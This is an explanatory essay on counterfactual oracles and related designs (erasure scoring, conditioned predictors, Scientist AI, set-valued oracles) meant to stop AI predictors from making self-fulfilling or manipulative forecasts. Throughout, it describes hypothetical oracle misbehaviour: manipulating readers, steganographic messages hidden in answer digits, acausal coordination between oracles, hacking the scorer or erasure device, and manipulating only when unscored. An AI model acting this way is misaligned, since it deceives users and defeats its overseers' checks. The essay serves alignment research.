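Cleaner training data doesn't stop an oracle from improving its score with self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive.

If developers always switch an oracle off before anyone reads its answer, the oracle is safe but useless. It has no incentive to manipulate people, but it has no incentive to answer well either. With a counterfactual oracle, developers instead hide only a few answers, chosen at random, and reward the oracle for those alone.

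### The erasure procedure

A single question goes through these steps:

1. The user asks for some quantity F that people can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a small probability such as 1 in 100.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the value of F, and scores the oracle on how close it came.
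5. If the device doesn't erase the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.

Write E for the erasure event and I for a number that is 1 when erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule. For a numerical answer, this means a rule whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice.

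With 𝔼 for expected value, the oracle's expected reward for the answer o is

P(E | o) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E, o]

Two assumptions simplify this. If the answer can't affect the chance of erasure, the first factor is the same for every answer and the oracle can ignore it. If nobody reads an erased answer, the answer can't affect F in the cases that count. With the squared-error rule, the oracle then only has to minimize

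𝔼[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)²

The answer doesn't change the variance of F, and the last term is zero when

o = 𝔼[F | E]

So the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Persuading a reader to release the oracle would bring no extra reward, because by the time anyone reads an answer, the oracle has already received a reward of zero and shut down.

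The argument also assumes that the automatic scorer works, that the oracle can't corrupt it, that the oracle optimizes only its reward for the current question, and that it can't predict the random device. An oracle that could predict the device could tell when people would read its answer. Those answers always earn zero, so it would have no reason to choose a true one over a dangerous one.

### A bank that fails if people expect it to

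Suppose a regulator asks an oracle for the chance that a bank will fail this year, and the answer becomes public. If the announced figure is below 20%, customers stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it is 20% or more, they withdraw their money and the real chance is 99%. (These numbers are invented.)

When an oracle announces p and the real chance is q, its expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

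| Announced chance of failure | Expected error if people read it | Expected error if erased |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.9311 |

An oracle scored on the answers people read does best by announcing a 99% chance that the bank will fail, because the announcement makes failure nearly certain, and a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a 5% risk. In the earlier newspaper example, the harmless forecast and the most harmful one earned the same score, but here the harmful forecast scores better. A counterfactual oracle does best by announcing 5%, and that forecast is still correct after people read it.

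The honest answer can still do harm. If the bank has a 25% chance of failing even without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle will announce 25%. Customers will panic and the bank will almost certainly fail. The oracle had no incentive to cause this, but the regulator still has to think about what will happen if the forecast becomes public.

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment on how outcomes differ when a prediction is hidden and when it is public. They trained a very simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw them, each company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of its predicted profit. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6.

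The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public predictions. By the experiment's formula, even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on public predictions. If the network had learned from public predictions instead, its forecast for the company in the example would have risen from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.9, and eventually to 10.5, where the forecast equals the profit.

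So readers of a counterfactual forecast may get a less accurate number than an ordinary forecaster could give. The experiment confirms what such an oracle learns to predict but doesn't test safety, since a network that outputs one number per company has no way to manipulate anyone.

### The design as a causal diagram

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues analyze the procedure with a diagram whose arrows represent causes. They say an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it could get a higher expected reward by setting that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the variable to the reward, after removing any information that is useless for the decision.

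An ordinary oracle's answer affects the state of the world, and the state of the world affects the oracle's reward. The oracle therefore has both an incentive to change the world and a means of doing so.

The random device switches between two diagrams, each missing one of these links. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads from the world to the reward and the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. When the device erases the answer, the incentive remains, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world, so the oracle has no means of acting on it.

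This proof covers only the routes in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues point out that such diagrams are approximations, and that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code. A designer diagramming the game would probably have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the program. An oracle's answer might similarly affect the scorer through a bug.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a single diagram with two copies of the world. The oracle's answer affects the actual world, while its reward depends on a copy where nobody reads the answer. This makes the oracle's goal easier to see, but the copy is imaginary, so developers need a way to find out what happens in it. They can do this by occasionally erasing an answer at random before anyone reads it, so that the situation in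 the copy actually occurs.

### Versions that don't score a reward

Koen Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* needs no erasures in the real world. The oracle learns a model of the real world, where people read its answers, and then plans in an altered copy of that model, where people always see a blank screen. It picks the text that would best predict events in the copy and displays that text to its real users.

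No answer is ever lost this way. However, the learning system has to predict how people would react to a blank screen without ever having observed one. As a partial solution, Holtman suggests using records of times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. If the oracle told them about the weather, they learned as little about the bank as they would from a blank screen.

That works as long as there are enough such records. If the regulator asks about the bank every morning, no record shows how customers behave without a forecast. A blank screen may also convey information, because users might conclude that the oracle has broken down and call in a technician.

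Armstrong's design can also work for a system that has no reward and simply predicts a sequence of observations. When an erasure occurs, the developers add a special marker, e, to the history h. The system always predicts the next observation as if the marker had just appeared. If nothing leaks, then for any two predictions p and p′ and any next observation x,

P(x | h, e, p) = P(x | h, e, p′)

This avoids the circularity of a public forecast, whose accuracy depends on the forecast itself. Comparing the system's predictions with and without the marker also provides a check. For the invented bank, a prediction of 5% with the marker and 99% without it would show that the public forecast is dangerous. But an ordinary predictor could happen to settle on 5% in both cases, so matching predictions wouldn't rule out a self-fulfilling forecast.

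### How it compares with ordinary training

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the design in machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a model makes a prediction, and training then adjusts the model slightly to bring its prediction closer to a known correct answer. An erasure means choosing the current question as a training example. Nobody may see the model's prediction before the correct answer is determined, because that answer has to come from a process the prediction can't influence.

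A model trained on historical data already meets this condition. Unlike such a model, a counterfactual oracle keeps learning while people use it. If the banking system changes, old data may give the wrong answer, and new erasures will gradually correct it. Wei Dai warns that the oracle might perform very badly in the meantime, perhaps in harmful ways.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which Wei Dai credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, recommends choosing the training examples at random after the system has responded. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave differently on the training examples than on the rest. Good performance on the hidden answers is then a reason to expect good performance on the answers people read.

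The guarantee is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose an oracle gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 questions and the device erases 1% of answers. On average, people will read 99 catastrophic answers for every one that reaches the scorer.

Developers can also depart from the original design by skipping the training step when people read an answer, instead of recording a zero. When the score is minus the squared error, zero is a perfect score, so recording it for answers people read could teach the system that bad answers are good if the learning method doesn't take erasures into account.

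### Patients without a risk score

Medical risk scores can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 30% chance of becoming seriously ill. Their doctors see the scores and give them extra treatment, which cuts the risk to 10%. If the hospital retrains the model on these results, the model will learn that such patients are fairly safe. Doctors will then stop giving them the extra treatment, and the risk will return to 30%.

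The hospital could avoid this by hiding the scores of a random set of patients, called a holdout set, from everyone and retraining only on those patients' results. The new model then still predicts 30%, the risk without a score, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat somebody.

Hiding scores harms some patients. If the hospital hides the scores of 50 patients in a group of 1,000, about 15 of the 50 will become seriously ill, compared with 5 if their doctors had seen the scores. Fifty patients also give only a rough estimate of the risk, with a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Hiding the scores of 200 patients would cut the standard error to about 3 points but lead to about 40 extra serious illnesses.

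The rules also have to be strict, because if doctors can look up a hidden score whenever a patient worries them, the holdout set no longer shows what happens without scores. A hospital doesn't have to worry that a simple statistical model will choose its scores for their effects on doctors. That simplicity makes the medical case useful for illustrating how to get clean data, but a poor test of whether erasures would restrain a capable agent.

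### Questions an automatic scorer can check

The scorer must determine the value of F without asking anyone the oracle might influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore let users ask only questions they can fully specify in advance, including where the scorer will look for the result.

Questions about share prices and election results are suitable. The question "Will this medical treatment work?" is suitable only if somebody actually tests the treatment whenever an erasure happens. Otherwise there is no result to score the answer against, and the oracle has no incentive to give a useful one.

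A user can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how to score the oracle so that it answers both parts honestly. If the oracle reports probability o, one such score is 2o − o² when the chosen outcome happens and −o² when it doesn't. Choosing an outcome with probability q then earns at most q² on average, so the oracle does best by choosing the most likely outcome.

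Answers to questions about what people should do are harder to score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of asking for the best way to deal with climate change over the next 100 years. People would have to follow the advice for a century before anyone could score it, and bad advice would do great harm.

Users can get around this by asking for a prediction of human work. For example, they might ask what a particular researcher would write after spending a year on a problem. If the device erases the answer, she spends the year on the problem, and the scorer compares her text with the prediction. Otherwise, the user gets the prediction immediately. At an erasure rate of 1%, a hundred predictions would require about one year of research.

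Wei Dai also worries that if the oracle can't predict a person exactly, its approximation may behave like a human-like agent with values no human has.

### No second opinion after an erasure

A user whose answer is erased will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If the first oracle expects the user to ask a second one, it will predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. It then gives 𝔼[F | E₁], where only its own answer is missing, instead of the 𝔼[F | E₁, E₂] the user wants, where people have neither answer.

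The user therefore has to wait to see what happens, even in an emergency. If the regulator would make an exception during a banking crisis, an oracle that can predict this will include the exception's effects in its crisis forecasts.

Another option is to have the oracle assume that everyone will ignore all its later answers too. This would make repeated questions harmless, but a world where every answer is ignored would almost never occur. With an erasure rate of 1%, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million. The people in that world would also behave strangely after asking many questions and never getting a reply.

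### The shortage of scored answers

Erasing answers more often gives the oracle more to learn from but makes it less useful. If one in 1,000 answers is erased, an oracle that answers one question a day gets a score about once every three years.

Even the experiment with 26 companies would need about 10,000 questions at a realistic erasure rate of 1%. If users pick companies at random, it takes about 100 erasures on average before every company has had at least one. One result per company is also very little data if profits vary from year to year.

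Armstrong and O'Rourke allow users to ask several questions at once and add up the scores. A batch of 100 questions then produces 100 scores from a single erasure, but the user loses all 100 answers. The results may also be closely related. The oracle would learn less from 100 forecasts about banks in the same month than from 100 forecasts from different years.

Developers would probably train the oracle on historical data first and use erasures only for later corrections. This would take far fewer resources than starting from nothing, and people wouldn't have to read the answers of an untrained system. But the oracle would then learn mostly from ordinary training and only a little from erasures.

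### Planted messages

Erasing an answer removes its influence but leaves everything else in the world, including any hostile AI. Wei Dai lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles don't solve. The oracle may predict that a hostile agent will take control of the data used to score it, in which case it will give the answer the agent wants.

Suppose a user asks for the text of next year's best alignment paper. If a hostile AI would publish that paper in the world where the device erased the prediction, an accurate oracle will predict the AI's text. The device rarely erases predictions, so the user will usually read that text.

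A hostile AI can prepare for this more easily than for an invented prompt about a solar flare or a chip shortage. Someone in its world asked the question, so the AI may be able to find the exact wording in the records. That raises s, the chance that a hostile AI would produce the text the predictor has to match.

It is less clear whether the AI would have a motive to publish the message. Doing so gains it nothing in its own world, where the prediction has already disappeared, and helps only in a world where the random device came out differently. The thought experiment known as counterfactual mugging involves a similar choice. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin and, when it lands tails, asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided it expected you to pay on tails. People disagree about whether paying is rational. An AI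 that would pay might also plant the message, while one that would refuse has no reason to.

An ordinary question has an advantage over the prompts in earlier sections because the only improbable event it requires is the erasure. But if a hostile AI could rig the random device, an erasure is evidence of such an AI. If the AI would always cause an erasure, the calculation is the same as for a catastrophe in a prompt. With the earlier baseline of 1 in 10,000, an erasure raises the probability of a hostile AI to about 1% if the normal erasure rate is 1 in 100, and to about 9% if it is 1 in 1,000. Making erasures rarer leaves more answers for people to read, but it also makes each erasure stronger evidence of a hostile AI.

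The world without answers may also be more dangerous than the one the readers live in. If people use the oracle's advice to prevent a hostile AI, they might cut the risk over the coming year from 20% to 5%. But the oracle always predicts the world where they didn't get the advice, and the risk there is still 20%.

Asking about the near future reduces the danger if the questions don't form a chain. If the user asks each month what text will appear a month later, and people in the predicted month ask another oracle about the month after that, a hostile AI ten years away could pass a message back through 120 predictions. To break the chain, users have to wait for one prediction period to end before asking about the next.

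Shorter answers help too. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. A user could combine the two designs and allow only whole percentages from 0 to 100 for the bank. A hostile AI could then send a message of less than seven bits, which is too short to contain a computer program. The limit would also rule out research papers, the answers that people most want from a powerful predictor.

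Wei Dai also describes a stranger version of planted messages, in which the oracle comes to believe it is probably in a simulation. If it expects the people running the simulation to change its training data at a certain moment, it may give whatever answer they have chosen, even if it is actually in the real world. This requires an oracle that takes very speculative hypotheses seriously, so it seems less urgent than the threat of a hostile AI in the ordinary future.

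### Two oracles that make each other right

Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle and publish its forecasts about the invented bank. Customers panic if either paper announces 20% or more. Each paper erases 1% of its forecasts, independently of the other.

When the first paper erases a forecast, the second one still publishes 99% of the time. If the second oracle forecasts a failure, the chance that the bank really fails is

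0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 98%

The first oracle's best answer is therefore 98%. The same is true of the second oracle, so both can keep forecasting 98% and be right. Forecasts of 5% would be equally stable, but the scoring doesn't guarantee that the oracles end up there. Neither has to know that the other exists, because each can learn from results that the other's forecasts caused.

If both papers use the same random device, they erase their forecasts together. Customers then see no forecast whenever the oracles are scored, and both oracles do best by announcing 5%. But everyone who runs an oracle on the subject has to cooperate, including competitors and foreign governments.

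More capable oracles might coordinate deliberately. Each could hide the design of an AI in the last digits of its answers, so that this AI would later give the other oracle a perfect score. This could work because when one oracle is scored, its own answer is hidden but the other oracle's answer usually isn't.

They could do this without exchanging messages. If two oracles reason the same way, each may conclude that including the design makes it likely that the other has included it too. An oracle that considers only what its own answer causes would reject this reasoning, since an erased answer causes nothing. Whether the plan works therefore depends on how the oracles make decisions, which developers cannot reliably choose.

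Using one random device for all known oracles reduces the incentive but may not remove it. An oracle that suspects others exist elsewhere could still include the design on the chance that they will too.

### Tampering with the erasure or the score

The proof assumed that an answer can't affect its own chance of erasure. If it can, the oracle may give up some accuracy to get the outcome it prefers.

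Suppose developers score the bank forecast as 1 minus the squared error. With an erasure rate of 1%, the honest answer of 5% has an expected reward of about 0.0095. Now suppose a bug doubles the erasure rate whenever the answer is 30%. That answer is less accurate, but its expected reward is about 0.0178, so the oracle will give it. People will read it 98% of the time, and when they do, it will cause a run on the bank.

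If the score is minus the squared error, the incentive reverses. Every score is zero or lower, so the oracle does best when people read its answer and it goes unscored, and it would favor answers that make erasure less likely. The incentive would vanish if the honest answer had an expected score of exactly zero, but to arrange that, developers would have to know in advance how uncertain each question was.

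It is more practical to keep the random device on a separate machine that never receives the text of the answer. Developers can also run the device only after the oracle has committed to an answer. An oracle that can affect other hardware might still get around these precautions.

Leaks are another weakness, since an engineer might look at an erased answer out of curiosity or find it in a backup. Occasional leaks don't matter for the bank forecast, because a forecast that causes a run would do better than a forecast of 5% only if erased answers leaked about 96% of the time.

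A hidden message is a much greater threat because it reduces accuracy so little. Changing the forecast from 5% to 6% raises the expected squared error by only 0.0001. If that change could carry a message that gave the oracle a perfect score whenever the answer leaked, a leak rate of about 0.2% would be enough to make up for the lost accuracy. A change of one percentage point can't carry much of a message, but extra decimal places could carry a long one with almost no loss of accuracy, which is another reason to round the answers.

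The oracle might also attack the system that scores its answers. Wei Dai originally argued in his post that the oracle couldn't cheat a system that only measures the distance between two stored numbers. In the comments, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that a physical machine still has to compute the score, and that making this machine hard to hack is the old problem of confining an oracle. Wei Dai replied that the risk seemed much smaller than when people judge the answer after reading it, but he later added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind about the original claim.

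Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't optimize for hacking the scorer. It adjusts a model in small steps to improve its score on examples like those it has seen, so hacking would become a problem mainly if training had already produced a system with a goal of its own.

### Goals that the reward doesn't determine

Following Christiano's reply, Wei Dai compared two systems that training might produce. One tries to minimize the real distance between its answer and the correct one, and the other tries to minimize the number the scoring machine records. They behave identically until they have an opportunity to hack the machine, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

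Even the first system may be dangerous, because it could reduce the distance by changing the correct answer, for instance by escaping and making the bank fail. Wei Dai concluded that developers need a system that acts as if it has no influence on the correct answer, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

As with a language model, training an oracle on historical records doesn't determine whether it accounts for its own influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes an oracle that predicts the actual world, including the effects of its predictions, from one that predicts a world without those effects. Scoring erased answers after deployment doesn't fully distinguish between the two, because an oracle that accounts for its effects will also account for an erased answer having none.

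An oracle could also care about later questions. It might then try to make the world easier to predict, or persuade its users to give it more power, so that later versions of it do better. Armstrong and O'Rourke reply that the reward must cover one question at a time, and that the oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer. But if the oracle already cares about later versions, shutting it down doesn't remove that concern.

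Evan Hubinger distinguished two ways this concern could arise. Developers might choose a training method that rewards success over many questions, for example by keeping the versions of a model that survive longest. Or the method might reward only success on the current question but still produce a model that optimizes for success on later ones, perhaps because such a model is simpler.

Wei Dai thought the second outcome unlikely for a supervised oracle under gradient descent. If a model gives a worse answer now to make future questions easier, training will push it toward better answers now. Hubinger was less confident, because an agent whose actions can affect later questions might naturally keep planning past the point where the developers consider the current question closed. Wei Dai agreed that such goals could arise in many ways and that solving the general problem would be better than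 blocking them one at a time.

Gradient descent gives some protection, because a model that keeps sacrificing accuracy on erased answers will score worse. It does not protect against a model that answers accurately whenever erasure is possible and manipulates readers only when it assigns zero probability to erasure. Any answer that people read scores zero, so manipulation in those cases does not lower the model's score.

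## Asking a model about a world where its answer is ignored

A counterfactual oracle learns to ignore its own influence because developers score only the answers they hide. A user who only prompts a predictor doesn't score its answers, so the prompt has to describe a situation in which nobody read the answer. For the invented bank, the prompt might contain a laboratory log in which staff recorded deleting a forecast before anyone read it, followed by the opening of a newspaper's review of the bank's year. If the model treats the log as genuine, it will predict how the year went when nobody had read the forecast.

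The user doesn't have to wait months for results or lose any answers. But the model was never trained to respond this way, so whether it does depends on what it infers from the log.

Hubinger and colleagues consider this kind of prompt because people in the world a predictor describes will probably use predictors. A predictor that picks its output for accuracy would favor stable, easily predicted outcomes, such as ones where humans are dead, because living humans are harder to predict. Users would probably not act on a forecast that looked terrible, but that only favors forecasts that look good to people, who are poor judges of complicated futures.

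A prompt in which everyone ignores a powerful predictor is suspicious, because people would rarely do that. One explanation is that a hostile AI has already taken over. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to people ignoring it for ordinary reasons, and a baseline probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile superintelligence. If that AI would certainly produce a log in which everyone ignores the predictor, the probability that a hostile AI wrote the log is about 91%. The user has avoided a self-fulfilling prediction, but the predictor will probably output what a hostile AI would write.

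### Letting a random number decide

Hubinger and colleagues propose a better prompt. People commit in advance to ignore the predictor's output whenever a random number generator, such as a quantum one, produces a particular number. The user then conditions on that number.

The commitment explains why people ignored the output, so the predictor doesn't need a hostile AI to explain it. Suppose the number comes up 1 time in 100. If nobody can influence the generator, it comes up equally often in worlds with and without a hostile AI. In the earlier formula, s and h are then both 1 in 100 and cancel out, leaving the risk at its baseline of 0.01%. The risk would be the same even if the number came up only once in a million times.

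This stops working if a hostile AI can fix the number. Let r be the normal chance of the number, and k the chance that a hostile AI, if one exists, makes it come up. The odds of a hostile author are then roughly

m · (k + (1 − k)·r) / r

With r at 1 in 100, an AI that always fixes the number raises the risk to about 1%, as with the rigged erasures in the last section. If k is only 10%, the risk is about 0.1%. The prompt can't rule out such tampering. A log can record that the laboratory used a quantum generator, but a hostile AI might have hacked the device or tricked the staff into using a different one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that conditioning on the number will still make a hostile AI somewhat more likely.

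Choosing a more common number reduces the problem, but people then have to ignore more answers. If they ignore half of them, even an AI that always fixes the number only doubles the odds, raising the risk to 0.02%. They could keep all their answers by inventing the commitment for the prompt, but then the predictor has to account for why anyone would make it. If it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to people making such a commitment, and a hostile AI would stage the whole story, the risk rises to about 9% even if the generator isn't rigged. Hubinger and colleagues say that the predictor should have evidence that people made the commitment, or at least that they were willing to.

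A common number also makes the people in the predicted world less likely to suspect that they are in a simulation. The user always conditions on the same number, so seeing it is evidence of being in a prediction, and this evidence is stronger if a real generator would rarely produce that number. If those people initially think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they are in a simulation, seeing a one-in-a-million number raises it to 99%, while seeing the chosen result of a coin toss raises it only to 0.02%. People who are nearly certain that they live in a simulation might behave quite differently from the people the user wants to learn about.

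### Predictors that predict one another

Deleting an answer hides it from readers, but other predictors may still be able to infer it. Suppose a second company asks its own model about the bank. That model predicts the deleted forecast and uses this prediction in a forecast that customers read. The first predictor's answer now affects the bank again, although nobody saw it.

Even without modeling each other, two similarly trained predictors could each treat their own output as evidence of the other's, like the oracles that reason alike in the last section. They could then pick a figure that comes true if both announce it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this essentially the same problem as an ordinary self-fulfilling prediction.

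The two newspapers in the last section had a version of this problem, and it gets worse with more oracles. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that when each of n oracles predicts what would happen in a world without its own answer, people in that world can still read the other n − 1 answers, so hiding one makes little difference if n is large.

Asking an oracle to predict a world where it doesn't exist causes a different problem. People in that world still want an answer, so they build another oracle. That oracle also predicts a world without itself, where people build a third, and so on. Each oracle's answer may influence the answer of the one before it, until the answers settle on a self-fulfilling prediction.

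A reader of the post suggested imagining a world where nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions, as if by a law of nature. Nobody there would gain anything by building a second oracle, and the world could otherwise be much like ours. But someone writing a prompt can't impose a law of nature, only state that people have so far failed to read any predictions, which is very odd and needs its own explanation.

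The post also considers replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives fixed answers. In the bank example, the simpler oracle might always announce the average failure rate for banks. The predictor would then predict what happens when people read that figure, so its forecast has no effect in the predicted world. This keeps the predicted world close to ours, but somebody has to choose the fixed answers, and the choice affects the prediction.

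Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the user probably has to condition on a world without any powerful AI systems, although excluding hostile ones was enough to avoid a malign simulated author. This is again a no-AI conditional, which may depend on an improbable catastrophe and also limits what the user can ask. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a world without AI could produce useful alignment research but not good policies for delaying advanced AI.

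### Blindness to consequences

Developers could try to build an oracle that never accounts for its own influence, rather than change which world it predicts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every relation between its prediction and the world it is predicting. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so only one answer is correct and the oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

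An oracle can predict an imaginary world without being blind in this sense. The post compares it to a person answering whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. That person knows the characters are fictional but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a bank whose customers never saw a forecast and still choose its words for their effect on real customers. The post argues that an imaginary world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle blind to its consequences.

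An oracle could also be blind to itself while predicting the real world. Its model of the world might fully describe the computer it runs on and the people who read that computer's output, without connecting either to the prediction it is making. To forecast the bank's future, it would have to predict the computer's forecast, which depends on the computer's own prediction of that forecast, and so on. This regress could still end in a self-fulfilling forecast. The post suggests such a forecast may be safer than one chosen for a purpose, but nobody knows which forecast the oracle would reach.

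Nobody knows how to train a consequence-blind oracle either. Training on historical data doesn't favor such an oracle over one that considers its own influence. Developers might hope the model learns a decision theory that ignores its effects on other agents and its correlation with similar models, but Hubinger and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to control.

One modest reason for optimism is that an oracle that simply reports its estimates scores as well on historical data as one that searches for the report with the highest expected score, and it does so with less calculation. Suppose forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate if announced. An oracle that maximizes its expected score would announce 80%, because the outcome would then be more certain. One that only reports its estimates has no basis for favoring either forecast, although something still has to determine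 which one it gives.

### Premises with zero probability

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach in its proposal for a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. The paper suggests asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no influence, for instance because someone immediately deletes the answer. The assumption can be false but must be consistent with what the system has learned.

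They concede that an impossible assumption leaves the answer undefined. The probability of an event A given a premise B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If B has zero probability, this is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective equally well, so a hidden goal could determine the answer without reducing accuracy.

In practice, the problem probably starts before the probability reaches zero. A question whose premise has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true has a definite correct answer, but training would hardly ever expose a wrong one. The random-number commitment helps with this too. If people ignore 1 answer in 100, the premise is clearly possible, and later training data can include cases where it was true.

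As a further safeguard, Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the answer could do harm. This judgment can give people a reason to withhold the answer but doesn't change the answer itself. The check would catch a forecast that could start a bank run. But customers who know that only dangerous forecasts are withheld may panic when no forecast appears.

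### Once someone reads the answer

A perfect prediction of what would happen if nobody read the forecast may still be the wrong thing to tell people. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise that nobody reads the answer becomes false as soon as somebody does, and that the user knew this when asking. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one they are in.

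In the last section, an honest forecast caused a run on a bank. Suppose the bank's risk is 30% if nobody sees a forecast, and publishing a figure of 20% or more still raises it to 99%. A predictor asked what would happen if nobody saw its forecast correctly gives 30%, but once the regulator publishes that figure, the risk rises to 99% and the forecast is 69 points too low.

No published number would be both accurate and harmless. A forecast of 10% would keep customers calm but be false, and a forecast of 99% would be accurate only because it caused the run. The regulator would do better to keep the forecast secret.

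The objection is strongest when people want to know what will happen after they read the answer. Sometimes they want to know what would happen if the answer were ignored, as doctors do with risk scores. A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank can also use the 30% figure privately. The objection matters less for research, since a valid proof stays valid after people read it. For research documents, the hostile author is the greater worry.

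### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig wants to stop the oracle from choosing among several forecasts that would each come true if made, but doesn't try to stop forecasts from influencing people, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle for her startup's chance of success, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, though 0.8 is unstable because a slightly lower forecast leads toward 0.1 and a slightly higher one toward 0.9. By announcing one of these forecasts, the oracle makes a decision about the startup that the founder didn't ask it to make.

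Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, C, according to a fixed rule. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces C, and f(∅) the chance if it announces nothing. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Readers can act on any part of the answer, or on none of it, and the resulting chance of success will still be in the set. The set contains no other values. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

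A simpler rule would only require f(C) to be in C. But then {0.1} and {0.9} would both qualify and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 would also qualify, though the founder would learn nothing from it.

To calculate the answer, Heitzig assumes that the startup has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, and that a vague forecast pulls the chance back toward 40%. The set therefore starts with 40%. Announcing 40% alone would lower the chance to 31%, so 31% goes into the set. Announcing both figures would make the chance 27%, so 27% goes in too. Repeating this step produces a set that contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered values up to 40%.

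The final set contains 10% but not the more optimistic forecasts of 80% and 90%, because the process starts at 40%, below the unstable value of 80%, and the reactions lead down toward 10%. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that must include all the self-consistent forecasts. It gives a range from 10% to 90%, and a founder who hears this range has about a 41% chance of success.

For the bank with a 30% risk, an oracle following the rule starts with 30%, predicts that announcing it would raise the risk to 99%, and reports both values. Publishing both would presumably cause a run too, so the rule removes the oracle's choice without making the forecast safe to publish. The rule works better for the original bank, with its 5% risk. Announcing 5% leaves the risk at 5%, so the oracle reports only that.

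The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives. Only the answer it does give leads to an outcome that anyone can check. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. The work is a preprint with proofs and a small numerical example, and nobody has tried the method on a trained oracle.

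### Training that never rewards consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI proposal in a different direction. The predictor it describes forecasts the effects of its own answers, so it isn't consequence-blind. Its training must instead be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between saved versions may favor a predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. The paper is also a preprint, with mathematical arguments and design requirements but no trained system.

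Training on a fixed set of historical records can satisfy this rule. Rewarding a chatbot for answers that users like breaks it, as does keeping whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release. Developers may add the results of published forecasts to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The formal definition uses a relabeling σ that leaves the past alone and swaps future events that were equally likely in advance, such as heads and tails on a fair coin. If Qₜ is the predictor after training step t, and ν gives the probability of each possible update, training is consequence-invariant when

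ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

If heads and tails are equally likely beforehand, training can't favor a predictor whose answers lead to heads over its mirror image, whose answers lead to tails.

In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is accurate, so accuracy alone would let the predictor steer the marker. If a finished predictor has this kind of symmetry and forecasts 70% at position 3, it must forecast 30% at position −3. It therefore can't push the marker toward position 10 from both sides of zero, but it could still push the marker toward zero, which is its own mirror image. Real predictors make lopsided errors while they are learning, so the requirement applies only to the training process.

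When a forecast affects its own outcome, ordinary computer code outside the predictor decides what to publish. It looks for a probability q that satisfies

q = Q(event | people see the forecast q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If several values qualify, the code chooses between them by written rules that people can audit, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the original bank, both 5% and 99% qualify, and the code would publish 5%. Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as another way to handle this step, although it produces a set where this design publishes a single number.

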